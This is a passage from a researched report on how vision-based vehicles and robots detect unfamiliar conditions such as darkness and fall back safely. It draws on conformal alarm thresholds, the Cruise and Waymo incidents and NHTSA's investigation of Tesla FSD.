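Digital images satisfy that condition, but the theorem guarantees success given enough data, and no one could collect that much. Even ALVINN's tiny images, with 256 brightness levels per pixel, would allow more than $10^{2300}$ different inputs.

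Fang and colleagues also prove that detection can be learned for narrower collections, including cases where the unfamiliar images differ clearly in both content and style. They conclude that we should not expect one detector to work everywhere. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) uses a weaker definition of learning, which makes detection learnable in several cases where the stricter definition ruled it out, though some cases without overlap remain impossible.

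The proof only partly applies to night images. Fang and colleagues define unfamiliar images as ones whose correct label is not on the network's list, but paint on a dark runway still has a correct label on the list. They also prove versions of their theorems for AUROC, which depends only on how a detector ranks familiar and unfamiliar images, not on their labels. That reasoning should extend to night if we count every night image as unfamiliar.

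More importantly, the theorems assume that the algorithm has no unfamiliar images to learn from and must handle a wide range of them. Neither assumption holds when engineers train a detector on night images to recognise only darkness.

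## What a fallback does and when it is safe

An alarm makes a vehicle safer only if whatever takes over does better than the network would have. The usual fallbacks are slowing down, switching to another sensor or a simpler controller, handing over to a person, and stopping. The table separates braking in the lane from pulling over because they have very different requirements.

| Fallback | Information | Time | Space | Effect of night |
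|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Own speed, distance known to be clear | A few seconds | Room for the traffic behind | Cameras see less far |
| Switch sensor or controller | A reading that the camera network did not produce | Almost none if the second system is already running | Whatever the second system needs | Little for lidar or radar, but a second camera may fail too |
| Hand over to a driver | A view of the road and of what the car is doing | As long as a slow driver needs | Clear road for all of that time | Headlights limit the driver's view |
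| Brake in the lane | Own speed | Braking time | Braking distance | Other drivers may see the stopped vehicle late |
| Pull over and stop | Position of the kerb and of everyone nearby | Longer than braking in the lane | A free place at the roadside | Cameras may miss a person or an obstacle on the way |

Braking in the lane is the only one of these fallbacks that can end a trip without any view of the surroundings. It suits the taxiing aircraft on an empty runway, but is much less suitable for a car on a dark motorway because the driver behind may not expect a stationary vehicle.

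### Slowing down in unfamiliar places

A vehicle can always stop in time for a stationary obstacle if it never drives faster than its view allows. If it takes $t$ seconds to start braking and then slows at a rate $a$, its speed $v$ has to satisfy

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d$$

where $d$ is the distance ahead that it knows to be clear. Suppose that $t$ is half a second and $a$ is 5 metres per second squared. If a camera reliably shows 60 metres of clear road by day, the car can drive at about 80 kilometres an hour. If it shows only 20 metres at night, the limit is about 43.

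The formula gives a safe speed only if the distance $d$ is accurate. If a network trained on daytime images misses a pedestrian at night, the calculated speed will be too high. The distance therefore has to come from a source other than that network, such as the scanning laser that Pomerleau's van used in the dark.

Richter, Vega-Brown and Roy (2015), in *Bayesian Learning for Safe High-Speed Navigation in Unknown Environments*, built a small car that mapped its surroundings with lidar. Their cautious planner, which they used as a baseline, treated every unmapped spot as a possible obstacle. As the car approached a blind corner, the planner slowed it from 4 metres a second to 1, so that it could still stop within the mapped space. (Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so this cuts it to a sixteenth.)

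They thought this rule was often too cautious, because a hallway that turns a corner usually continues beyond it. They trained a second planner to predict the chance of a collision from four quantities, including speed and the distance to the nearest known obstacle. In familiar kinds of places, it drove 80 per cent faster than the cautious planner, without a collision in their tests. Where it had no similar training examples, its predictions reverted to the cautious rule.

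That version worked from a few hand-picked measurements. *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017) used camera images instead, which made a separate detector necessary. Richter and Roy paired a collision-avoidance neural network with an autoencoder trained on the same images. When the autoencoder marked an image as novel, the robot ignored the network's prediction and returned to safe behaviour that the designers had specified in advance. This is an early example of a fallback triggered by an unfamiliar image alone. In familiar kinds of environment, the robot drove 50 per cent faster than a safe baseline.

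The detector's score was the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Chen, Yoon and Shao (2019), in *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning*, report that Richter and Roy set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores on the training images. About one familiar image in a hundred would then cause a false alarm, or one every ten seconds at ten images a second. That rate would make a taxi that pulled over at every alarm useless, but it is tolerable for a robot that only slows down, because a false alarm at worst returns the robot to its baseline speed for a moment.

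A fallback that keeps the robot moving also gives it a way to learn. As Richter explains in *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, the robot can start with no training at all, drive cautiously, label its own images and so enlarge the set of places it can treat as familiar. In principle a robot could learn about darkness like this, provided that its cautious mode worked in the dark. A robot that stops and waits for help, one of the two responses proposed in *Anytime online novelty and change detection for mobile robots*, would learn much less. (The other response is to avoid unfamiliar places altogether.)

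The hallways made detection fairly easy. Richter and Roy warned that comparing images pixel by pixel would not work well on varied, real roads, and Chen and colleagues confirmed this with 45,000 images of ordinary driving. Chen and colleagues' detector instead compares local structure, using only the parts of the image that matter to the steering network. It separated the road from an indoor track perfectly, but its measure is less sensitive to light. In one example, adding noise to an image lowered its similarity to the original from 1 to 0.64, whereas brightening it by an equivalent amount lowered it only to 0.98. A detector built for busy roads might therefore be slow to detect dusk.

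Another experiment with a small robot car casts doubt on out-of-distribution detection as the trigger. *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (2018) describes a car trained in one building and tested in another with different hallways, floors and walls. Among unusual images, an image's improbability added little useful information for avoiding collisions. Slowing down for all of them would still have been safe, but often unnecessary.

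### Handing over to a driver

A driver who has been using a phone needs time to look up, work out what is happening and take the wheel. If the camera network keeps steering during that time, the car is relying on the component that the alarm has just given reason to doubt. A handover at night therefore needs a second fallback until the driver takes over, such as slowing down with lidar guidance.

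The length of the gap depends heavily on the driver. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of take-over times in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Drivers took longer on average when they were holding a device or doing something else that needed their eyes. They were quicker when the situation was urgent, when the request came as a sound or a vibration, and when they had already done a take-over in the experiment. Age had no consistent effect.

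The analysis also found that the average time and the spread of times rise together. In an invented example, attentive drivers take 3 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1 second, and distracted drivers take 6, with a standard deviation of 2. To cover drivers up to two standard deviations slower than average, the car must allow 5 seconds for the first group and 10 for the second. At 100 kilometres an hour, it travels 139 metres in 5 seconds and 278 in 10. A designer who looked only at the averages would add 3 seconds for distraction instead of the 5 that the slower drivers need.

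Real drivers may well be slower than these studies suggest. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, caution that the participants knew they were in an experiment and that some took much longer than the average. They describe collisions as outliers in the distribution of take-over times, so the average driver is the wrong one to design for. The analysis also measured only how soon people took control, not how well they then drove.

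Nobody seems to have settled how much time a driver needs to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) offer a hypothesis about how the time available affects a driver's performance, and present it as a first step towards designing sufficient time budgets. At nightfall, the car can request a handover early because the light fades over many minutes. When a car enters an unlit tunnel at noon, its camera gives only a second or two of warning, so the car would need a map to know about the tunnel in advance.

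In general, the fallback must still be reachable when the alarm occurs. Slowing down early helps with this, and the taxiing aircraft's controller goes further by planning movements that always leave a fallback available.

### A pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

When no driver is on board, the last resort is usually a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the industry document defining the term requires only a "stable stopped" condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the remaining risk need not be the smallest possible, and the definition does not cover the danger of the manoeuvre used to reach that condition.

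A crash in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023 showed that danger. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, with the pedestrian trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

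The car detected the collision that triggered the fallback but misinterpreted it. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software's choice between pulling over and staying put depended partly on where the vehicle was hit. The software mistook the frontal collision for a side impact and chose to pull over. Neither Cruise nor Koopman describes an OOD alarm. It was dark apart from street lighting, but the outside investigation did not list darkness as a contributing factor.

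The crash is still directly relevant to fallbacks for unfamiliar inputs, because the car's fallback relied on the same faulty picture of the scene as the driving it was meant to replace. Pulling over safely depended on where the pedestrian was, and the car had just lost track of her. Its lidar could not detect objects properly so close to the bodywork. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the car's software only briefly detected them and never identified them as belonging to a person. A car whose network cannot interpret a dark street would have a similar problem if its fallback used that network to find a safe place at the kerb.

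A signal from the wheels ended the manoeuvre early. The trapped pedestrian resisted the car's movement, one wheel spun, and the car entered a degraded mode that brought it gradually to a stop. Without this, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. The wheel signal worked because it did not depend on the cameras or the lidar, although it did not indicate that anyone was there.

The investigators found no hardware or software failure. Koopman takes this as evidence that engineers have to look for functional insufficiencies, which are design limits that cause harm even when every part works as built. Cruise nonetheless recalled the collision software in all 950 of its systems and said the updated software would have kept the car stationary. It estimated that without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, too rarely for ordinary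 test driving to catch.

Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but this was too late to help because it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for them after the collision, even if it blocked the road. He suspects that Cruise had a motive to avoid such waits, since its cars had drawn intense criticism for stopping in traffic.

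### Many vehicles falling back at once

That criticism had some merit, as Waymo's cars showed in the same city two years later. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation before they proceed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the staff only give advice and do not take over the driving.

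The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told a city hearing, covered by The Voice of San Francisco, that the cars mostly coped at first, but that by evening their requests were overloading the remote staff. Cars waited for answers and added to the congestion. Waymo then paused its service and told the fleet to pull over and park, so it could return the cars to their depots in waves.

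Dark traffic signals triggered these requests, and Waymo again does not describe an OOD alarm. It attributes the requests to a precaution from its early deployment that had worked in smaller outages. The requests caused trouble because so many cars made them, though each request was sensible on its own.

Suppose 20 remote workers each take a minute to handle a request, and 800 cars normally send one request an hour each. The staff can answer 20 requests a minute and receive about 13. If a power cut triples the requests to 40 a minute, the backlog at first grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the newest request faces a ten-minute wait. The backlog forms because the power cut affects many cars at once. If their difficulties were unrelated, so many cars would hardly ever need help in the same ten minutes.

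Stopped cars also hindered the emergency response. Waymo told the state regulator that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, with one wait of 53 minutes. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the company treats each car as independent.

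Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems fair, but it also means that testing one car can't establish whether a fallback is safe. The number of cars and staff and the space at the roadside are also part of the design.

Waymo's remedy is to use the fallback less often. Jain explained in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that the company can now message the whole fleet in a regional outage, so that cars don't have to contact remote staff at dark signals. This should prevent the same queue of requests. Whether it makes the junctions safer depends on how many of the old confirmation checks had prevented a mistake, which the figure of 7,000 crossings doesn't show. The message also helps only if the company has recognised the event.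 Koopman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), wants regulators to require proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake, which might also cut the connection to the remote staff. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets* that Waymo paused its service there again in November 2026, after several cars got stuck at flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

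If every car in a fleet had a network trained only on daytime images and a detector that worked perfectly, the detectors would all trigger the fallback within the same hour at nightfall. A fallback that was harmless for one car could then fill the streets with stationary cars. The operator knows when the sun will set, so it could bring the cars in beforehand. It couldn't plan around a bank of fog in the same way, and would need enough staff and safe stopping places for every car the fog reaches.

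## Choosing the alarm threshold in a simulated aircraft

In the taxiing experiment, Sinha and colleagues designed the alarm and the fallback as one system. Their method, Fallback-Safe MPC, keeps the aircraft able to stop safely at all times and sets the alarm threshold from recorded errors. In model predictive control (MPC), a controller plans several seconds ahead, carries out the first step, and then plans again.

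### The simulated runs

The aircraft taxis at about 5 metres a second and must stay within 6 metres of the centre line. A small network estimates the aircraft's offset from the line and its heading from a 256-by-128-pixel greyscale image, and a separate sensor, assumed to be perfect in the simulation, measures its speed. The OOD score is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on the same clear-morning images as the network.

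Every run starts in clear weather. In a third of the runs, the simulator then adds one of seven disturbances: darkness, motion blur, image noise, rain, rain with blur, snow on the tarmac, or snow both on the tarmac and in the air. The severity ranges from barely noticeable to almost no visibility. The disturbance starts 13 to 19 seconds into the run and builds up over 5 seconds, so darkness arrives much faster than it does at dusk. In a separate demonstration of 20 runs, the network's estimates got worse as soon as rain began, and the aircraft left the runway every time.

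Sinha and colleagues treat an estimate as reliable if it is within 1.3 metres of the true offset and 7 degrees of the true heading, and call anything worse a perception fault. Widening these limits makes the fallback take over less often, but the controller then has to leave room for larger errors even in good weather.

### Keeping a safe stop within reach

A recovery set is a collection of states in which a vehicle can stay safe indefinitely without its camera network. For the aircraft, these are the states in which it is stopped anywhere on the runway. The aircraft must be able to reach one of them from wherever it is when the alarm sounds, and by then its position estimate may be useless.

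The controller therefore makes two plans at every step, one to continue the taxi and one to bring the aircraft into the recovery set using only the speed measurement. The second plan has to work for every true position and heading that the tolerated errors allow. Both plans begin with the same action, which the controller carries out. If the alarm sounds at the next step, the aircraft has already completed the first step of the fallback plan and can continue with the rest without needing the new image.

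Suppose the aircraft needs 10 metres to brake and seems to be pointing straight down the runway. Its true heading could be 7 degrees off, which would carry it 10 × sin 7° ≈ 1.2 metres sideways while it brakes. It could also be 1.3 metres further from the centre line than the network estimates. To be sure of stopping on the runway, it must keep its estimated offset below 6 − 1.3 − 1.2 = 3.5 metres. This limit applies even in perfect weather, before any alarm.

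If no alarm sounds, the aircraft still has a valid fallback plan at the next step, which is to finish the old plan and then stand still. An aircraft that starts with a safe way to stop therefore always has one, provided that the alarm sounds no later than the first perception fault.

A simulated drone shows what happens without this planning. The drone has to cross a strip of ground where it must not land, such as a busy road. It gets its position from a camera and its speed and tilt from other sensors. If the camera network fails, the drone has no position reading to correct for wind, which can push it about a third of a metre each second, so its fallback is to land. The recovery set has two parts, the ground on either side of the strip.

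With Fallback-Safe MPC, the drone slowed down as it approached the road, while it could still land on the near side. It crossed only once the controller had found a plan for landing on the far side. A comparison controller flew normally and looked for a landing place only after the vision had failed. By then the drone could not reach either side, and it landed on the road. The simulation assumed a perfect alarm, so better detection would not have helped the comparison controller.

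The recovery set depends on the task. In another simulation, the drone was trying to land, and the fallback was to abort and climb above 2 metres. A controller that did not plan for this fallback flew the drone into the ground when its vision failed.

### From recorded faults to a threshold

An autoencoder's reconstruction error has no natural cut-off, so Sinha and colleagues set one with conformal prediction. This family of methods uses past scores to limit future errors without assuming a particular distribution for the scores. They run the system while recording the aircraft's true position. In each run with a fault, they note the OOD score when the error in the position estimate first exceeds its tolerance. They take only one score per run because the runs are independent, while successive images are too alike to count as separate evidence.

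Suppose they have recorded 99 faults and sorted the scores from lowest to highest. The score of a new fault from the same conditions is equally likely to take any of 100 places, from below all 99 to above them all. If the alarm sounds when a score reaches the fourth-lowest recorded fault score, it misses the new fault only if that fault's score takes one of the bottom four places, which has a probability of 4 per cent.

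In general, the alarm sounds at a score $s$ when

$$\frac{G(s) + 1}{n + 1} \le 1 - \delta$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded faults and $G(s)$ is the number of them with scores above $s$. (The method breaks ties at random.) The probability of a miss is then at most

$$\delta + \frac{1}{n+1}$$

For a limit of 5 per cent with 99 faults, $\delta$ is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. The alarm sounds when at most 95 of the recorded scores are higher than the current one, so at least four must be at or below it. The term $1/(n+1)$ allows for rounding, but it makes the rule slightly stricter than necessary here, since using the fifth-lowest score as the threshold would give a miss rate of exactly 5 per cent.

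The most cautious threshold the data can supply is the lowest fault score, and a new fault falls below it with probability $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of recorded faults. With 19 faults this is exactly 5 per cent, which leaves $\delta$ at zero, and the rule then sounds the alarm on every image. Certifying a useful alarm therefore takes at least 20 recorded faults at 5 per cent and at least 100 at 1 per cent.

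| Recorded faults | Alarm sounds when the score reaches | Chance of missing a new fault |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Any value, so on every image | 0% |
| 20 | The lowest fault score | 4.8% |
| 40 | The second-lowest | 4.9% |
| 99 | The fourth-lowest | 4.0% |
| 199 | The ninth-lowest | 4.5% |

These percentages are averages over all the sets of faults that could have been recorded for calibration. If the 20 recorded faults happen to have high scores, the lowest of them is too high a threshold and will miss too many faults. The chance that its true miss rate exceeds 10 per cent is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12 per cent. With 99 faults, the corresponding chance is about 1 per cent.

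The guaranteed limit on misses holds even if the score is useless, but a bad score makes the aircraft less available. If the score had nothing to do with the network's errors, the fourth-lowest of 99 fault scores would lie below about 96 per cent of all scores, so the aircraft would hardly move before the alarm stopped it.

Recording faults takes effort because somebody has to let the network fail while measuring the true position. The 2026 paper *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, which studies robots that follow written instructions, uses successful runs for calibration instead. This limits false alarms in familiar conditions, but it doesn't limit missed failures.

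### Results from 900 test runs

Sinha and colleagues recorded 100 runs for calibration and tested the system on 900 new runs with the same mix of weather. The share of faults the alarm missed stayed within the promised limit at every setting. False alarms were close to zero even when the limit on misses was 5 per cent.

About 33 of the 100 calibration runs would have had a disturbance, and the mildest disturbances may not have caused a fault. With 20 to 39 faults, the rule sets the threshold at the lowest fault score, so a single run probably determined the 5 per cent threshold. False alarms were still rare, which suggests that the autoencoder separated clear runs from faulty ones very well.

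In runs with a 10 per cent limit, the aircraft never left the runway. The researchers worked out that without the fallback, over 80 per cent of the interrupted runs would have ended off the runway. The other stops, up to a fifth of the total, were unnecessary in hindsight, but they weren't necessarily false alarms, because an aircraft can have a perception fault and still stay on the runway. Sinha and colleagues want future monitors to react only to errors that would lead to an accident.

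The paper does not report the night runs separately, so it does not show whether darkness alone caused any faults. A third of the runs had one of seven disturbances, including darkness, which works out at about 5 calibration runs and 43 test runs in darkness. The limit on missed faults applies only to the whole mix of runs. If all seven disturbances caused the same number of faults, the alarm could miss 35 per cent of the faults in darkness and still meet an overall limit of 5 per cent by catching all the others.

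Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, examined night separately, using the same simulator but a different network. They calculated which starting positions and headings would eventually lead the aircraft off the runway. Night made some starts more dangerous and others safer. From one position, the centre line was not clearly visible to the network in the dark, and it steered the aircraft off the runway, although the aircraft taxied normally in the morning. From another, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centre line in the morning, but not at night, when the marking was too dim.

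An alarm that stopped the aircraft whenever it got dark would therefore prevent some accidents but also interrupt some runs that were safer in the dark than in daylight. Chakraborty and colleagues also found that large position errors sometimes did no harm, while small ones sometimes led the aircraft off the runway, so a fixed tolerance such as 1.3 metres is only a rough measure of danger.

### Conditions missing from the calibration

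The limit on misses assumes that faults in use resemble those in the calibration runs. When they don't, the bound becomes

$$P(\text{miss}) \le \delta + \frac{1}{n+1} + \text{TV}$$

The last term is the total variation distance, the largest difference between an event's probability under one set of conditions and its probability under the other. The events concern the aircraft's true state, the network's estimate and the OOD score at the first fault. If 30 per cent of the faults in use are of a kind that never occurred in calibration, the distance can be 0.3, which raises a limit of 5 per cent to 35 per cent. If every fault is of a new kind, the distance can be 1, and the formula then provides no guarantee.

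An unforeseen night could be such a case. The alarm might still work, since dark images may well get high scores, but nearly black images can also score below a threshold that engineers calibrated on rain and snow.

Engineers can keep a guarantee if they know in advance how large the change could be, as *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) shows for a related way of measuring the change. In the formula above, if the distance is at most 0.02, a target of 3 per cent preserves an overall limit of 5 per cent. The stricter target raises the minimum number of recorded faults from 20 to 33. It's hard to see how anyone could justify a bound such as 0.02 for a night they have never sampled.

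Chakraborty and colleagues tested how well a threshold works at a new time of day. They trained a classifier on morning and night images from three airports to recognise those that would lead the aircraft off the runway, and set its threshold to catch 99.5 per cent of them. On evening images from those airports and two new ones, it caught 99.2 per cent on average. Recalibrating the threshold with some of the evening images restored the 99.5 per cent, but overall accuracy fell from 89.8 to 87.3 per cent because the classifier rejected more safe images. The test was fairly easy because the aircraft failed from much the same positions in the evening as in the morning.

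Another remedy is to set a separate threshold for each condition. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, tried this with a network that finds road users in camera images. Their threshold determines which detections the network reports, not when a fallback starts, but the calibration problem is the same. When the threshold was calibrated on clear days to miss at most 20 per cent of objects, the network missed 28 to 36 per cent at night. Separate thresholds for night-time conditions brought the rate back to 20 per cent, but with 43 to 117 false detections per image.

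A car could not drive with that many false detections if each one could trigger braking. A lower threshold could not recover every missed object either, because the network produced no usable detection for 11 to 18 per cent of the objects. Taylor and colleagues also compared the thresholds by a weighted total of errors, counting each miss as a fixed number of false detections. By that measure, separate thresholds did about as well as a single one. Separate thresholds restore the limit on misses but do not make the network better at telling objects from background.

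The system also has to identify which condition it is in. Taylor and colleagues could not reliably identify fog from the camera alone, though a clock or light sensor would be enough to identify night. To avoid needing a label for the condition, *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) trains a second network to estimate, from one unlabelled image, how many objects a detector is finding and how many false detections it is making at each threshold. This network is trained on artificially altered labelled images, so its estimates could be wrong in a condition unlike any of the alterations.

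For the aircraft, a separate night threshold with a 5 per cent limit would need at least 20 faults in darkness. With the random mix of weather, getting that many would take about 420 runs, even if every dark run caused a fault. Simulating dark runs on purpose would be much quicker, but it would only cover conditions that the engineers foresaw. *SAFECAST* (2026) has the same limitation. It adds deliberately altered runs to the calibration of a failure detector for robots. This improved detection in changed conditions but did not restore the formal guarantee for arbitrary changes.

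A threshold can also adapt after deployment. For robot arms, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, adjusted the threshold after every successful run, aiming for false alarms in 10 per cent of successes. If the alarm had sounded during the run, they raised the threshold by 0.045, and otherwise they lowered it by 0.005. The increases and decreases cancel out when one successful run in ten has a false alarm. After 1,000 successes, the overall false-alarm rate must be within about 2 percentage points of the target, regardless of how conditions have changed.

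That guarantee doesn't cover misses either. Jadhav and colleagues separately retrained the monitor's last layer after each run to better tell failures from successes. On 434 recorded runs of real arms, retraining raised the AUROC from 0.536, close to chance, to 0.656 after a change of task or software. Both adjustments require knowing how each run ended, but if an aircraft brakes at every alarm, nobody learns whether it would otherwise have left the runway.

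### Resuming after an alarm

Fallback-Safe MPC cannot return to normal operation after an alarm. The aircraft stops and stays stopped, even if the cause was a brief shower. Engineers could not simply add a restart and keep the same guarantee, because the calibration covers only the first fault in each run.

Chakraborty and colleagues use a reversible fallback. The aircraft slows by 0.01 metres a second each time the classifier flags an image, and normal control resumes as soon as an image looks safe. At 25 images a second, stopping from 5 metres a second would take 20 seconds and about 50 metres if every image were flagged. The fallback reduced the share of starting states that led off the runway from 25.75 to 14.83 per cent, so more than half of the dangerous starts remained dangerous. Unlike Fallback-Safe MPC, this system does not reserve a safe stopping route before the alarm.

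*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same group as the taxiing experiment, keeps the reserved routes and adds a decision about whether to resume. A fast alarm compares each observation with the robot's earlier experience. When it sounds, a slower language model assesses whether the anomaly is dangerous, while the controller keeps the robot on a path from which it can still reach each available recovery region. If the model finds no danger, the robot carries on, and otherwise it goes to the region the model selected.

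In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone reached the chosen region every time, compared with 23 per cent of the time under Fallback-Safe MPC. The older controller did badly because it does not allow for the language model's response time, which the simulation set at up to 1.5 seconds. On a real drone's computer, GPT-4 queries with step-by-step reasoning took about 19 seconds on average, and keeping several routes open for that long would be much harder.

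This system lacks the guarantee on misses because its alarm threshold is a percentile of the scores on familiar observations and is not calibrated on faults. The language model can also make the wrong choice. In a test on written descriptions of unusual flight scenes, GPT-4 failed to call for a fallback in 11 per cent of the dangerous cases and called for one in 10 per cent of the harmless cases.

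## Detecting poor visibility in cars on the road

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. It relies on cameras alone, so Tesla added software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has been investigating since October 2024 whether this software works. No source describes it as an OOD detector, and its job is narrower, but it also has to raise an alarm early enough to be useful.

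### Nine crashes and a late warning

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD began with four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, described in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). In one, the car killed a pedestrian, and another involved an injury. At first NHTSA was asking broadly whether FSD reacted properly to poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 it published two more documents under the same title, one closing the first phase and one opening an engineering analysis. By then the investigation covered nine crashes, still with one death, and had grown from about 2.4 million to 3.2 million vehicles. Aninda Chakraborty (2026), in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, explains that NHTSA has to complete this kind of analysis before it can pursue a recall.

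NHTSA has also made the alleged defect more specific. It now suspects that the "degradation detection system" fails to detect impaired cameras or fails to warn the driver appropriately. In the crashes it reviewed, the system missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. In its answers, Tesla reported further crashes of this kind. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

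Tesla introduced the system when it began to drop radar from its cars in mid-2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. Even for those three, this is a weak claim, because an earlier warning can still come too late. NHTSA is concerned about both the original and updated versions of the system, and is examining six more recent incidents.

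We can't calculate how often the detector misses from these nine crashes, because the file includes only cases where something went wrong and doesn't count the foggy drives on which the warning came in time. The true number of crashes could also be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, which NHTSA thinks may have led to under-reporting.

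In *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Lambert (2026) found that Tesla redacts nearly all the crash narratives it has to file, along with the software version and whether the road was inside the system's approved operating area. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact essentially none of their narratives. Without the redacted entries, outsiders can't tell whether a Tesla crashed within its operational design domain (the conditions the system was designed for) or after leaving it.

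### From the fog bank to the driver's foot

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, contains 24 requests. One of them divides the response to poor visibility into intervals and asks Tesla how long each one lasts:

- from the moment an obstruction comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage
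- from recognition until the driver gets an alert
- from the alert until the system disengages

NHTSA also wants to know how the system recognises an obstruction (it suggests confidence scores or monitoring the sensors' status), whether the car brakes or steers before the system disengages, and which conditions the system cannot recognise.

The division is useful because a delay in any interval uses up some of the same limited time. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 kilometres an hour, or 27.8 metres a second, when low sun blinds its camera, and a stationary car is 250 metres ahead. Braking at 5 metres per second squared takes 77 metres, so the car must start braking within the next 173 metres, which it covers in 6.2 seconds.

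| | Quick recognition | Slow recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Glare begins until the system recognises it | 1.0 s | 4.0 s |
| Recognition until the alert | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Time left for the driver to start braking | 4.7 s | 1.7 s |

These times are invented, but they show how a detector can identify glare correctly but too late to help. An attentive driver who needs 3 seconds stops in time in the left-hand column and hits the stationary car in the right-hand one. Both cases would count as correct detections.

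If FSD disengages soon after alerting the driver, nobody may be steering for a few seconds, but waiting longer prolongs the car's reliance on the impaired cameras. FSD drivers are supposed to watch the road throughout, so they should be able to take over faster than a driver who is reading a book. NHTSA doubts that this held in practice, and says the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they were responsible for stepping in.

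In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime, which may have made the alert easier to miss. NHTSA has asked for any studies of how the change affected drivers' responses. A plausible reason for the change is that drivers were getting too many alerts, but Tesla has given no public explanation that confirms or rules this out.

NHTSA's questions address the trade-off between misses and false alarms. The agency asks Tesla for the detector's alarm thresholds and for counts of correct alarms, false alarms, misses and cases where the detector correctly gave no alarm. It also asks about every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes altered the miss rate. If Tesla raised a threshold to prevent needless braking, the answers should show how much this raised the miss rate.

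Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The document's contents aren't public. Radar would have been an independent check of the kind discussed earlier, because sun glare that blinds a camera doesn't affect radio waves.

According to NHTSA, Tesla told investors in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its cameras. In March 2026, the agency did not know when Tesla had deployed the relevant update or in which cars. In its July letter, it asked for tests and for Tesla's view on whether the technique would have helped in each crash. Even if the technique works as described, it deals only with glare and can't reveal a car hidden behind thick dust.

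Tesla's answers to NHTSA's 24 requests were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on the individual crashes, the driver alerts and the reduction of false alarms. The deadline for the request about the timed intervals remained in August. By early December 2026 there was no sign of published answers, a recall or a decision to close the case, so the defect remains an allegation.

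### A blinded camera and a clear night

In this investigation, NHTSA uses the term "reduced visibility condition" only for circumstances that the vehicle cannot clear, such as airborne dust or a light source that stops the system from classifying objects or the path ahead. Darkness alone does not qualify. A footnote explains that headlights may clear it, as wipers may clear ordinary rain. A dark road could presumably still qualify if the headlights did not reveal enough, or if an oncoming light dazzled the camera.

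That definition makes sense for a detector of poor visibility, but it does not cover the errors a network trained on daytime images can make at night. When the sun blinds a camera, the pedestrian's outline is missing from the image, and no amount of training would let a network find it. On a well-lit street at night, the outline may be sharp, but a network trained on daytime images may still misread it, as the Zurich experiments showed.

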